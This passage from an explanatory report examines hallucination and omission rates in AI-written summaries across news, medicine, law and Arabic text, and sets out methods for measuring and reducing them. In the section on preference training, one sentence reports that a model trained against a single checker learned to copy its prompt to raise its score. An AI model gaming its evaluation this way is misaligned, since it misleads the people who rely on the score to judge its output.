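Like the broadcasters' studies, two other tests from 2026 measured answers to questions rather than summaries of a given text. The company Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions, and nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms*. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so its grading mistakes affect the 36% figure. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact asked five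 chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The chatbots usually answered correctly but sometimes presented old figures as current, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*.

### Apple's notification summaries

Apple's news alerts are a purer case of summarising, because the iPhone condensed text that news apps had sent it. In December 2024, some users saw a false alert under the BBC's logo that Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing the chief executive of UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. Other false alerts under the BBC's logo said that Luke Littler had won a darts final that hadn't yet started, and that the tennis player Rafael Nadal had come out as gay, according to Advanced Television's *Apple suspends AI news after BBC complaints* (2025).

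The BBC complained in December. Apple first promised only to make it clearer that AI had written the summaries, but publishers and press groups said this wasn't enough. In January 2025 Apple switched the summaries off for news and entertainment apps and put them in italics for other apps, as the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts* reports.

The news summaries came back later that year with iOS 26. AppleInsider's *Apple brings back notification summaries for news in iOS 26* reports that users saw a red warning during setup that summarisation "may change the meaning of the original headlines". Each summarised news alert now also carries a label. 9to5Mac's *iOS 26 brought back a controversial AI feature, here’s what’s new* reports that its writer used to notice about one wrong summary a week across all apps but couldn't recall any since news summaries returned. This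 is one person's impression, and a false alert is hard to notice without opening the article.

AI Forensics' *On-Device Foundational Biases* tested Apple's model by having it summarise 900 short scenarios that were deliberately ambiguous about people from different social groups. In 15% of cases, the model invented an association that the text didn't support, compared with 6% for Google's Gemma3-1B, a model a third of its size. In a larger test, the text left open which of several professions a pronoun referred to, and the model picked one anyway in 77% of its summaries. Ordinary headlines are rarely that ambiguous, so these results would overestimate the error rate for news alerts, but they do show that the model settles questions its source leaves open.

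### Meetings and other speech

Someone summarising a meeting has to keep track of who said what and whether the group agreed. The EBU and BBC found that AI assistants made such mistakes even when working from written reports of speech. ChatGPT attributed a remark by Ukrainian minister Yulia Svyrydenko to President Zelensky, although the cited article named the right speaker. Copilot presented opinions about NATO from an interview with a Czech politician as facts. It also reported only one of the two sides in an article about a radio debate. Overall, 6% of answers had significant problems separating opinion from fact. A raw transcript is probably harder to summarise accurately, because no journalist has sorted out the speakers.

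The rates given earlier for speech are not a good guide to current meeting assistants, because both studies tested models that are now old. The studies also counted different errors. Asgari and colleagues counted only hallucinated sentences in consultation notes, while Belem and colleagues also counted off-topic and repeated points in conversation summaries.

Automatic checkers also score lower on meetings than on news. In the claim-by-claim tests by Tamber and colleagues, the seven entailment checkers averaged 61% balanced accuracy on TofuEval's council meetings and 74% on AggreFact's news summaries. Differences in how people labelled the two datasets may explain some of that gap. Still, a hallucination rate for meeting minutes deserves less trust than one from the same checker for news articles.

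### Legal and government texts

A small change in the wording of a rule can change who is breaking it. Gemini said a new British law would make it illegal to buy disposable vapes, but the law banned selling and supplying them. In an answer to Czech radio, Perplexity said surrogacy "is prohibited by law" in Czechia, where the law neither prohibits nor permits it. Both answers stay on topic but get the legal effect wrong. Checkers tend to accept claims that mostly match the source, so they could easily miss errors like these.

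Errors in the order of events can matter just as much. ChatGPT wrote that Merseyside Police reopened a murder investigation after a court had cleared Peter Sullivan, who spent more than 38 years in prison. According to the BBC article it cited, the new investigation began while the appeal was still under way. The BBC's reviewer called the error unfair to the police and expected that it would have led to a complaint if a journalist had written it.

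Summaries of official statistics can also give a figure for the wrong period. In Full Fact's test, Gemini's figure for migrants reaching Britain in small boats in the first half of 2026 was 12,210. Gemini had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from the total up to 1 August, 14,526. The subtraction was correct, but the result still included the arrivals on 1 August. Both input figures were genuine, so anyone who checked only whether they appeared in the source would have missed the mistake.

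These are single errors in answers to questions, so they don't give a rate for summaries of contracts, statutes or judgments. Vectara's leaderboard includes legal articles, but a model, HHEM, judges the summaries, not lawyers. To produce a rate that a law firm could use, lawyers would have to compare each claim with the source text and count dropped exceptions separately from invented terms. Either mistake in a contract summary could cost a client money.

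### Languages other than English

*AraHalluEval* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) provides the most detailed human check of summaries in Arabic. Twelve models each summarised 100 Arabic news articles. Two native speakers compared every summary with its article, and a third settled their disagreements. The table shows the share of facts in the summaries that were wrong, followed by the number of *fabrications* and *inconsistencies*, two common kinds of error, per 100 summaries. A fabrication is invented content, and an inconsistency contradicts or departs from the article.

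| Model | Wrong facts (%) | Fabrications | Inconsistencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.1 | 1 | 10 |
| o3 | 3.2 | 2 | 12 |
| Allam 7B (Arabic) | 6.6 | 1 | 20 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 7.5 | 3 | 17 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.8 | 10 | 37 |
| QwQ-32B | 14.7 | 8 | 39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 21.2 | 19 | 37 |
| Noon 7B (Arabic) | 27.7 | 31 | 58 |
| Jais 6.7B (Arabic) | 34.4 | 21 | 42 |
| Gemma 3 | 41.0 | 43 | 61 |
| Fanar 9B (Arabic) | 48.6 | 46 | 75 |
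| Bloom 7B | 54.5 | 51 | 59 |

Alansari and Luqman's results for summaries don't support their conclusion that Arabic models consistently hallucinate less than multilingual ones. Allam did very well for its size, but Fanar was second worst of the 12 models, and the difference between the two groups wasn't statistically significant. They also state that factual errors outnumbered faithfulness errors for every model, but their published totals show the reverse for eight of the 12. The distinction matters little here, because the annotators also judged the "factual" errors in summaries against the article.

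In Alansari and Luqman's study, QwQ-32B slipped into a language other than Arabic 46 times per 100 summaries, a problem specific to working outside English. They count this as a faithfulness error, so QwQ-32B's average score is almost as bad as Noon's, even though its share of wrong facts is about half as large. The share of wrong facts is a better measure of whether a summary is true to its source.

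The best models' results don't look much worse than those in English. GPT-4o's 2.1% is slightly below the 3% of claims that Ravichander and colleagues found unsupported for GPT-4 in English. But the articles, annotators and models all differed, so comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of language.

Alansari and Luqman compared Arabic and English directly, but with questions that models answer from memory. All five models they tested gave more wrong answers in Arabic, by between 2 points for GPT-4o and 10 for o3. A model that knows fewer facts in Arabic could still summarise an Arabic article faithfully, so this result may not apply to summaries. The psychiatric study described earlier is more relevant, since its model drew unsupported clues more than twice as often from Korean notes as from English translations of them. Given both results, it seems likely that weaker models,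 at least, are less faithful outside English.

The EBU and BBC study covered 14 languages but wasn't designed to compare them. The share of answers with significant issues ranged from 26% to 67% across broadcasters. With about 120 answers per broadcaster, chance alone would produce a range of roughly 36% to 54%, so some of the differences are real. These differences could come from the language, how much of a broadcaster's content the assistants could reach, or how strict the reviewers were. The clearest language effect was that assistants left out links less often when answering in English.

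It is also unclear how much worse the automatic checkers are in other languages. The accuracy figures for HHEM, MiniCheck and their competitors come from English datasets, and the checkers were trained mostly on English material. Alansari and Luqman relied on human evaluation because they considered automatic metrics unreliable, especially for Arabic, but they didn't test any checkers. Until someone does, a team summarising Arabic documents shouldn't assume that a checker's English accuracy applies.

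### Can the domains be ranked?

The results for GPT-4o show why ranking domains would be unreliable. Four tests of the model all used news or news-like text.

| Test | Material | Judge | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara, early 2025 | Short articles | HHEM | Summaries flagged | 1.5% |
| Alansari and Luqman | Arabic news articles | Native speakers | Wrong facts | 2.1% |
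| EBU and BBC | News questions, sources found by ChatGPT | Journalists | Answers with any significant issue | 36% |
| Bao and colleagues | Short articles chosen because checkers disagreed | Trained annotators | Summaries with unwanted hallucinations | 40% |

(The BBC lists GPT-4o as the default model behind the free version of ChatGPT it tested.)

The rates vary partly because some studies count errors per fact and others per summary. If a summary contains ten facts and errors are independent, an error rate of 2.1% per fact means that about 19% of summaries contain at least one error. GPT-4's rates in medicine vary just as widely, so news can look safer than medicine, or the reverse, depending on which two studies one compares.

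A fair ranking of domains would keep the model, prompt, scoring unit and judge the same and change only the documents. Vectara's subject categories come closest to this. But a checker that is less accurate on some material, as the seven entailment checkers were on council meetings, could make summaries in one domain look less faithful than equally faithful summaries in another.

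## Can every statement be supported and the summary still mislead?

A faithfulness score covers only the statements in a summary, so a summary can get a perfect score and still mislead. This news item continues the invented story of the Bergen pool.

> From October to December, Bergen ran a free bus to take members of the three school swimming clubs to a pool in Åsane. Sixty children signed up, but 41 stopped coming, most of them because the journey took more than an hour each way. Seventeen of the 19 who stayed said they would use the bus again. The council called the result disappointing and will not run the bus next term. The clubs still have no other place to train.

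Suppose a model summarises it like this:

> Bergen ran a free bus to take young swimmers to a pool in Åsane. Sixty children signed up, and almost 90% of those who stayed to the end said they would use the bus again.

The item supports all three claims (17 out of 19 is 89%), so the faithfulness score is 100%. But most readers would conclude that the bus was a success and that about 50 children liked it.

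The summary's main fault is omission. Readers expect a summary to mention anything that would change their view, so they will assume that few children dropped out. Leaving out the dropouts and the council's decision also shifts the emphasis to the satisfied children and makes a disappointing result sound cheerful. FACTS Grounding disqualifies responses that don't adequately address the request, but its judges would have little reason to reject this summary.

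Emphasis can also shift when a model summarises many texts at once. *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews* (Zhai and Ching, 2026) argues that this happens with Amazon's summaries of customer reviews. Fake reviews use similar wording, so they create more of the common themes that the summaries pick out. Such a summary could match its source reviews and still give too much weight to the fake ones.

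### Broader conclusions in science summaries

A summary can also drop the qualifications that limit a finding. In *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) looked for such omissions in 4,900 summaries by ten models. Of these, 4,300 summarized 200 abstracts from medical and general science journals, and 600 summarized full medical articles.

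A conclusion counted as *generalised* in the study if it described a whole category of people or things without giving a quantity, used the present tense, or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" of one type of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not significantly increase" these heartbeats, which presents one study's result as a general fact.

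Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 had generalised conclusions. The table shows how many of each model's 100 summaries of the abstracts had generalised conclusions. A dash means Peters and Chin-Yee didn't test that combination.

| Model | Group | Plain request | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | Older | 19 | – |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Older | 34 | 46 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Older | 50 | 56 |
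| Llama 2 70B | Older | 51 | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Newer | 31 | 24 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Newer | 40 | – |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | Newer | 41 | – |
| DeepSeek | Newer | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | Newer | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Newer | 89 | 93 |

The range of 26% to 73% for overgeneralising in the paper's abstract covers only DeepSeek, ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. It is the increase over the 20% of abstracts that already had generalised conclusions.

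Asking for accuracy made generalised conclusions more likely for every model tested except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Overall, the odds were 1.9 times as high, with a 95% interval from 1.1 to 3.3. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this explanation. They tried only one wording, so a more specific instruction, such as to keep the past tense and the study's limits, might work better.

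The newer models averaged 52 generalised conclusions per 100 summaries with the plain request, compared with about 39 for the older ones. This comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers used the older models through a programming interface and most of the newer ones through chat websites. They used the same interface and settings for both Llama models, though, and the newer one did much worse.

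Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant difference between the Claude models' summaries and the abstracts, and they recommend Claude for summarising science. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet broadened 22 of the 100 medical conclusions and narrowed only two, an imbalance that would almost never occur by chance. It did better than most of the other models but shared their tendency to broaden conclusions.

The study also compared models with experts who summarise medical research for doctors in *NEJM Journal Watch*. For the same 100 articles, the odds of a generalised conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. The paper describes this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. For example, if 30% of the experts' summaries had generalised conclusions, about 68% of the models' summaries would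 have them, a little over twice as many. Other human writers, such as university press officers, might overgeneralise more than these experts.

### Is a broader conclusion unfaithful?

Under a strict definition of support, a conclusion broader than the source's is usually unsupported, because a result from one group of patients doesn't entail the same result for everyone. According to one abstract's conclusion, weekly doses of 0.75 or 1.5 mg of dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for them. It omitted the doses and the 26-week period, and added a claim about safety that doesn't follow from that conclusion.

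Many of the other cases are milder. For each prompt given to the four older models, Peters and Chin-Yee counted the same number of overgeneralised summaries as summaries that changed the past tense to the present. A change of tense therefore seems to have been enough to count as overgeneralising, and many readers would accept that the present-tense version follows from the original.

The results also depend heavily on how medical abstracts are worded. Of the 100 general science abstracts, 88 already had generalised conclusions, so models had few left to broaden. With the plain request, the number of generalised conclusions was 33 higher in GPT-4 Turbo's summaries than in the 200 abstracts, and the medical half accounted for 30 of that increase.

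Grawitch argues in *AI Overgeneralizes Science* that an abstract is too strict a standard for judging summaries, because abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, discussion sections often generalise much further, and readers expect some interpretation in a summary. This is a good objection to treating every change of tense as a distortion, but it doesn't justify leaving out the dose and length of a drug trial. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that some generalisations are justified, and they didn't assess whether the evidence supported the ones they counted.

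Grawitch also had ChatGPT 5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarise the study itself, using its three prompts, and didn't reliably find the same problem. Newer models may be better, but a test on one document isn't enough to establish that.

Peters and Chin-Yee didn't run automatic checkers on their summaries, so it is unclear how often checkers would catch these changes. Checkers tend to accept claims that mostly match the source, and a change of tense may alter only one word. Llama 3.3 70B broadened 71 of the 100 medical conclusions, but HHEM flagged only 4.1% of its summaries on Vectara's leaderboard. The texts and prompts were different, so this only hints that HHEM misses such changes. Model judges can be stricter. FaithJudge, for example, flagged a summary by Grok-3 for dropping the word "reportedly". Peters and Chin-Yee published their labelled summaries, so anyone could test the checkers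 on them.

### Changes of tone

*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often summaries change the tone of their source. Six models, all small or now old, summarised Amazon reviews and broadcast interviews. GPT-4o mini then labelled each source and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from its source's in 26.4% of cases.

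Few of these changes reversed the tone completely. *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, breaks down the changes for four of the models. At most 2.2% of a model's review summaries made a negative review positive, and at most 1.8% made a positive review negative. The most common change in reviews was from positive to neutral.

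Some changes may also come from the labelling, because many texts mix praise and criticism but must get a single label. In one example, a customer liked a tablet's apps and said it was still enjoyable most of the time, but complained about its storage and decided to return it. GPT-4o mini labelled the review neutral but labelled GPT-3.5 Turbo's summary of it negative. The summary accurately reports the praise, the complaints and the return. It sounds more negative because it omits that the customer still enjoyed the tablet, but a reader could reasonably have called the original review negative too.

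The researchers also tested whether a change of tone affects what people would buy. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, they asked 70 people to read either original reviews or model-written summaries of them. People who read the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for those who read the reviews. The difference is 32 percentage points, or about 62% in relative terms, though the university calls it "32% more likely".

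The team chose examples with extreme changes of tone, such as from negative to positive. The experiment therefore shows that a large change can sway readers, but a typical summary probably has a smaller effect.

The 60% hallucination rate often mentioned in press coverage of the study comes from a separate test, not from the summaries. In that test, models had to judge whether news items from after their training were true. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* puts the figure in a headline about summaries and wrongly says the test questions were about the products.

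### Missing events and altered memories

Mattea Sim, Yael Eiger and Tadayoshi Kohno found much larger omissions in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (2026), but in summaries of videos rather than documents. ChatGPT and Gemini wrote 20 summaries of two 25-second animations in which a car turns at a junction and hits a pedestrian. On average, the summaries omitted 51.6% of the central details, according to The National's *AI-generated summaries can manipulate memories, study says* (2026). Nineteen of the 20 didn't mention the collision.

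The prompt asked for everything important in at least 300 words, according to Centrum.cz's *AI vynechala v souhrnu videa polovinu klíčových detailů*, so a lack of space can't explain the omission. The models more likely failed to recognise the collision in the video, a problem that wouldn't arise with a written report of the accident. The 51.6% omission rate comes from only two nearly identical videos, so it isn't a general rate even for video.

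The researchers then tested how a false detail affects memory. Participants watched an animation and, 24 to 48 hours later, read a summary that the researchers had prepared using ChatGPT. The researchers had deliberately named the wrong road sign at the junction in some summaries and the correct one in others, according to Techno-Science's *ChatGPT can alter your memories*. The researchers analysed answers from 328 participants, whom they had told to rely on their memory of the video. Only 44.8% of the people given the misleading summary picked the right sign, compared with 83.6% of those given the accurate one. Telling participants that an AI had written the summary made no significant difference.

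The wrong sign contradicted the source, an error a checker could in principle catch, so this experiment shows the harm an unfaithful summary can do. Part of the gap may also come from the correct summary reminding people of the answer. Still, witnesses and meeting participants may not be reliable at correcting a summary from memory, because reading it may change what they remember.

### Measuring coverage

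Finding omissions requires a measure of *coverage*, the share of a source's important points that appear in the summary. A person or a model lists the points, then checks the summary for each one:

coverage = important points included / all important points.

A summary's coverage score depends on who decides which points are important. The item about the Bergen bus has about seven points: the bus service, the 60 children who signed up, the 41 who dropped out, the long journey, the 17 satisfied children, the council's decision and the clubs' lack of a pool. The summary includes three of them, so its coverage is 43%. If the list contained only the dropouts, the council's decision and the lack of a pool, which arguably matter most to parents, coverage would be zero.

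Alessa and colleagues avoided making such a list by splitting each source into three equal parts and measuring how similar the summary was to each. They measured similarity using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. They counted a summary as favouring the beginning if its similarity to the beginning was more than 0.05 higher than its similarity to the middle. In the published version, this happened in 10.1% of cases.

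This method assumes that every part of the source matters equally. Alessa and colleagues defended that assumption for reviews and interviews, but the academic overseeing the paper's peer review objected that summarising would then be pointless. News articles usually start with the main facts, so favouring the beginning may be the right choice. Similarity is also a rough guide to content, since a summary that called the Bergen bus a success could be nearly as similar to the article as one that called it a failure.

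Better coverage doesn't guarantee balanced emphasis either. The team had Llama 3 8B summarise each third of a review separately, then joined the results. Average similarity to the source rose from 0.843 to 0.910, but the share of summaries that favoured the beginning also rose, from 7.0% to 15.1%.

Whether coverage and faithfulness trade off depends partly on how errors are counted. Covering more points usually takes more claims, and each claim is another chance for error. A leaderboard that counts a whole summary as unfaithful if it contains a single error therefore gives an advantage to models that leave things out.

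However, the error rate per claim doesn't have to rise with coverage. In the two blinded medical comparisons described earlier, physicians omitted about half as much as the models but made about as many unsupported statements. To show whether a model can also include more without making more unsupported statements, a test would have to report both the model's coverage and its error rate per claim, for summaries of similar length.

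## What lowers the rate, and how can the result be checked on one's own documents?

The easiest way to lower a hallucination rate is to write less, so a drop is more convincing if the study also measured how much of the source the summaries still covered. It is also more convincing if the study didn't score the result with the same checker it used to guide the change, but few studies meet both conditions.

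### Instructions and length limits

Telling a model to use only the source takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it works is weak. GPT-4 put unsupported statements in 42% of the emergency summaries described earlier, although its prompt forbade additions. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) tested more complex and repeated instructions, but it measured only how closely the summaries resembled a reference text, which is poor evidence about unsupported statements.

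Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, had clinicians count the errors in patient summaries by Llama 3.1 8B and rate the summaries' relevance and fluency out of 5. The clinicians didn't know which method had produced each summary.

| Method | Unsupported | Contradicted | All errors | Relevance | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
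| Plain prompt | 21 | 8 | 29 | 3.23 | 4.05 |
| Model revises its own draft | 29 | 2 | 31 | 4.20 | 4.58 |
| Model revises passages a detector marked | 17 | 5 | 22 | 3.95 | 4.53 |
| Training on preferences | 7 | 8 | 15 | 3.90 | 4.05 |
| Training on clinicians' summaries | 50 | 7 | 57 | 3.03 | 4.53 |

The prompt in the second row instructed the model to treat the record as authoritative and not to invent diagnoses, medications or dates. Contradictions fell, but unsupported statements rose by more. The prompt also instructed the model to add any important missing information, which may have contributed to the rise.

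A length limit gives a model fewer chances to make errors. Alotaibi, Mughus and Ahmed (2026), in *A Red Teaming Framework for Large Language Models*, had models summarise 100 Arabic articles, first with no length limit and then in at most 50 words. Five model judges compared each summary with its article, and no people checked the verdicts. The judges called summaries inaccurate in 7.20% of their verdicts without the limit and 5.04% with it, a reduction of about 30%.

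The drop comes entirely from one judge. For the five models tested both ways, Llama 3.1 70B flagged 67 summaries without the limit and 11 with it, while the other four judges together flagged 115 both times. Llama may have detected an improvement that the others missed, or it may be stricter with longer texts.

Alotaibi and colleagues accept that shorter summaries have fewer chances to go wrong, but argue that this can't be the whole explanation because the model Jais-70B became less faithful under the limit. However, Jais wrote no summaries under the limit, and their figures for it, 15.67% and 18.2%, are the shares of summaries it flagged when it served as a judge.

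The loss in coverage is unclear for a similar reason. The paper cites a completeness score of 0.798 as a sign that the Arabic model ALLaM keeps the essential information, but the results table lists 0.798 as the average score ALLaM gave when judging summaries. ALLaM's own summaries averaged 0.465.

### Deleting, quoting or rewriting in a second pass

A second pass checks a finished text and changes whatever fails. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) compared three kinds of change on 916 RAGTruth responses that a detector had flagged, 204 of them summaries. Qwen 2.5 32B checked every claim against the source. The system then deleted each failed claim, replaced it with source text, or rewrote it. If the replacement also failed, the system deleted the claim. The table shows the percentage of responses that three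 model judges still considered hallucinated.

| | Unchanged | Delete | Quote the source | Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: Qwen 2.5 32B | 93.6 | 54.4 | 61.9 | 65.2 |
| Judge: Llama 3.1 70B | 91.4 | 65.3 | 69.1 | 70.5 |
| Judge: Gemma 2 27B | 99.2 | 95.0 | 96.4 | 97.7 |
| Claims kept | 100 | 62.0 | 71.6 | 79.3 |

Deletion removes the most errors and the most content. Its benefit is 39 points with Qwen as the judge, but Qwen also chose the claims to delete. The benefit is 26 points with Llama as the judge and four with Gemma. All three judges are probably too strict, since human annotators found hallucinations in only 81% of the unchanged responses. Nobody rated how useful or readable the repaired responses were.

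Much of the deleted text was probably sound. Annotators had marked errors in only 40% of the rejected claims that the team could match to human labels. The second pass also edited 83.5% of the responses in which annotators had found no errors.

One rejected claim gave a woman's arrest date, which the source didn't support, and her possible prison term, which it did. Deletion removed both details, while quoting and rewriting kept the prison term. But quoting can also lose information. In another response, it replaced a claim about a restaurant's atmosphere with a sentence about the menu, which was faithful to the source but told the reader nothing about the atmosphere.

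Linking each claim to a source passage doesn't change the summary's wording. It should also make checking faster, since annotators spend most of their time locating evidence, as Ding and colleagues found. But a link doesn't prove that the passage supports the claim, as the misreported sources in the HalluHard test showed.

Rewriting can introduce new errors. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) describes a system that repeatedly checks and corrects its answers. An audit followed 59 real hallucinations through this process and found that 38 were fully corrected. The final answers still contained 49 genuine errors, 17 of which came from the corrections. In 15 other audited cases, the checker rejected a correct claim and the system rewrote it into an error. The system also weakened some medically reasonable claims until the checker accepted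 them, which made the answers less informative.

In the clinical study, revision guided by a detector left 22 errors, compared with 29 for the plain prompt. Clinicians counted the errors, so the detector had no part in the scoring. Relevance and fluency also improved. But with so few errors, a difference of seven could easily be due to chance.

### Training on preferences

Preference training uses pairs of texts to make a model more likely to produce the better one relative to the worse one. Seethakantha and colleagues built their pairs from first drafts and detector-guided revisions. The trained model made 15 errors instead of 29, without needing a second pass for each new summary. Only unsupported statements decreased, while contradictions stayed at eight. The improvement is only borderline statistically significant by a standard test, and the figures come from the best of the paper's training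 variants.

Training on clinicians' own summaries nearly doubled the number of errors, to 57. Clinicians draw on more of the record than the section the model received, so the model probably learned to add details that weren't in that section. Models trained on the BBC journalists' introductions had the same problem.

In *TrueBrief*, Lakara, Shi and Silavong (2026) made their own worse examples by replacing names and figures in reference summaries with false ones and paraphrasing some sentences to include unsupported details. They trained Qwen2.5 models of four sizes. The table gives the percentage of statements that GPT-4o judged supported, followed by GPT-4o's completeness rating out of 5.

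| Parameters | Before training | Trained on reference summaries | Trained on preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 72 / 2.57 | 73 / 2.54 | 77 / 2.66 |
| 1.5 billion | 81 / 3.22 | 84 / 3.15 | 86 / 3.20 |
| 3 billion | 91 / 3.30 | 93 / 3.52 | 93 / 3.43 |
| 7 billion | 95 / 3.30 | 96 / 3.79 | 96 / 3.80 |

Preference training raised faithfulness by five points for the two smallest models. It added only one or two points for the others, and ordinary training did equally well for them. Completeness and fluency hardly fell, and both rose for the 7-billion-parameter model. The errors planted in the reference summaries had to be moderate, because heavier changes made the training less effective.

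GPT-4o's faithfulness score also determined which version of each model was kept, so the same measure was used to guide the training and grade the result. Even summaries that people labelled free of hallucinations average only 97% on this score, which leaves the largest model almost no room to improve. These results therefore give little reason to expect large gains for today's much bigger models. Using one checker for both purposes can also train a model to raise its score without improving its output, as Ant Group found when its insurance model began copying its prompt.

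### What human reviewers catch

Many organisations rely on a person to correct the draft. Biro and colleagues tested this in 2025 by having 20 primary care physicians review 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained known errors, according to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. Epocrates reports that between 13 and 15 of the physicians failed to deal with the errors adequately, so only 25% to 35% caught a typical error. If reviewers caught 30% of unfaithful summaries, they would lower a 5% rate only to 3.5%. Detection rates for summaries could differ from those for replies.

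Reviewers do much better with some other drafts, such as notes made by speech recognition. *For the record*, a review of research on AI note-taking, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people corrected such notes. A misheard word often makes no sense in its sentence, so it may be easier to notice than an invented statement, which usually reads well. The review also warns that omissions are hard to spot, and reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft.

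Reviewers also miss errors that occur naturally. In the hospital study by Small and colleagues, AI drafts still contained more false content than physicians' drafts after editing. The trainee doctors had changed a smaller share of the AI drafts, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*. In the survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, clinicians said they verified about 70% of AI-drafted content on average. Those who trusted the tools more checked less, and those who had seen errors checked more.

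Reviewers probably miss more errors under time pressure. In *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), 28 participants made estimates from pathology images with AI advice. Under time pressure, their reliance on the advice rose from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, while their confidence hardly changed. The experiment involved no summaries and measured reliance instead of missed errors, so it can't show how many more errors a hurried reviewer would miss.

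An organisation can test its reviewers by planting one realistic error in each of 100 draft summaries, mixing these with ordinary drafts, and withdrawing them after the test. Some of the planted errors should be omissions. If reviewers catch 30 of the 100 errors, their estimated detection rate is 30%, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points.

### Estimating the rate on a collection

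Suppose a company has 5,000 model-written summaries, 3,500 of letters and 1,500 of long reports. It first has to decide what to count. For example, it could count a summary as unfaithful if any claim in it fails the source-only rule.

Annotators should label each claim separately and combine the labels by a fixed rule, because overall verdicts tend to be too lenient. Even sentence-level labels can be too lenient. Zhang and colleagues found that annotators had passed some sentences that were partly unsupported. Two people should label each summary against its source, without seeing each other's labels or any checker's verdict. They can then discuss disagreements, and a third person can decide any that remain.

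The sample should include enough of each type and length of document. Suppose the company draws 200 summaries of letters and 200 of reports at random, and finds 4 and 24 unfaithful ones, or 2% and 12%. Letters make up 70% of the collection, so the overall rate is

0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 12% = 5%.

Simply dividing 28 by 400 would give 7%, because reports make up half of the sample but only 30% of the collection. The margin of error for the weighted rate is about ±1.9 points. For a simple random sample of 400 with a 5% rate, it is

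1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 400) ≈ 2.1 points.

Reducing that margin to one percentage point would take about 1,800 summaries. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a new prompt has halved a 5% rate, the company would need about 900 summaries from each prompt. If it reports a rate per claim instead, it should still base the margin on the number of summaries, because claims in the same summary aren't independent.

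Finding no errors doesn't mean that the rate is zero. The 95% upper bound is the rate p at which a sample of n summaries would have only a 5% chance of containing no errors:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

For 300 summaries, p is about 1%, and for 30 it is about 9.5%, so checking only a few dozen can't rule out a serious problem. These intervals don't account for errors that both labellers missed.

### Adding a cheap checker

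A checker can read thousands of summaries, and a few hundred human labels can correct its verdicts. PPI++, described earlier, uses the formula

estimate = human rate + λ × (flag rate on unlabelled summaries − flag rate on labelled summaries).

The weight λ is higher when the checker is more informative. Suppose people find 15 of 300 summaries unfaithful (5%), and the checker flags 14% of those 300 and 13% of 5,000 others. With λ = 0.27, the estimated rate is 5% + 0.27 × (13% − 14%), or about 4.7%.

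*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* gives formulas for the margins of error of several such methods. The table applies them to a true rate of 5%, with 300 human labels and 5,000 other summaries that only the checker has labeled. Each column heading gives the checker's sensitivity, then its specificity.

| Method | Checker at 80% / 90% | Checker at 90% / 98% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±2.5 | ±2.5 |
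| Correction for sensitivity and specificity | ±5.1 | ±2.1 |
| Formula above with λ = 1 | ±3.7 | ±1.9 |
| Formula above with the best λ | ±2.2 | ±1.6 |

With the weaker checker, two of the methods give less precise results than ignoring the checker. Even with the best λ, the weaker checker saves only about 70 human labels, compared with about 400 for the better one.

People can also focus on the summaries the checker flags. Fisch, Maynez and colleagues showed in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (2024) that dividing the material into groups can make such estimates considerably more precise. *Can Unconfident LLM Annotations Be Used for Confident Conclusions?* (2024) describes a related method that uses a model's stated confidence to choose what people label, then adjusts for that choice to avoid biasing the estimate.

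For example, the weaker checker would flag about 675 of 5,000 summaries. About 200 of those would be unfaithful, as would 50 of the 4,325 it passed. If people label 150 summaries from each group and weight the two rates by group size, the margin of error falls to about ±1.8 points with the same 300 labels. The 150 passed summaries would probably include only about two unfaithful ones, so the final interval needs a method designed for small counts.
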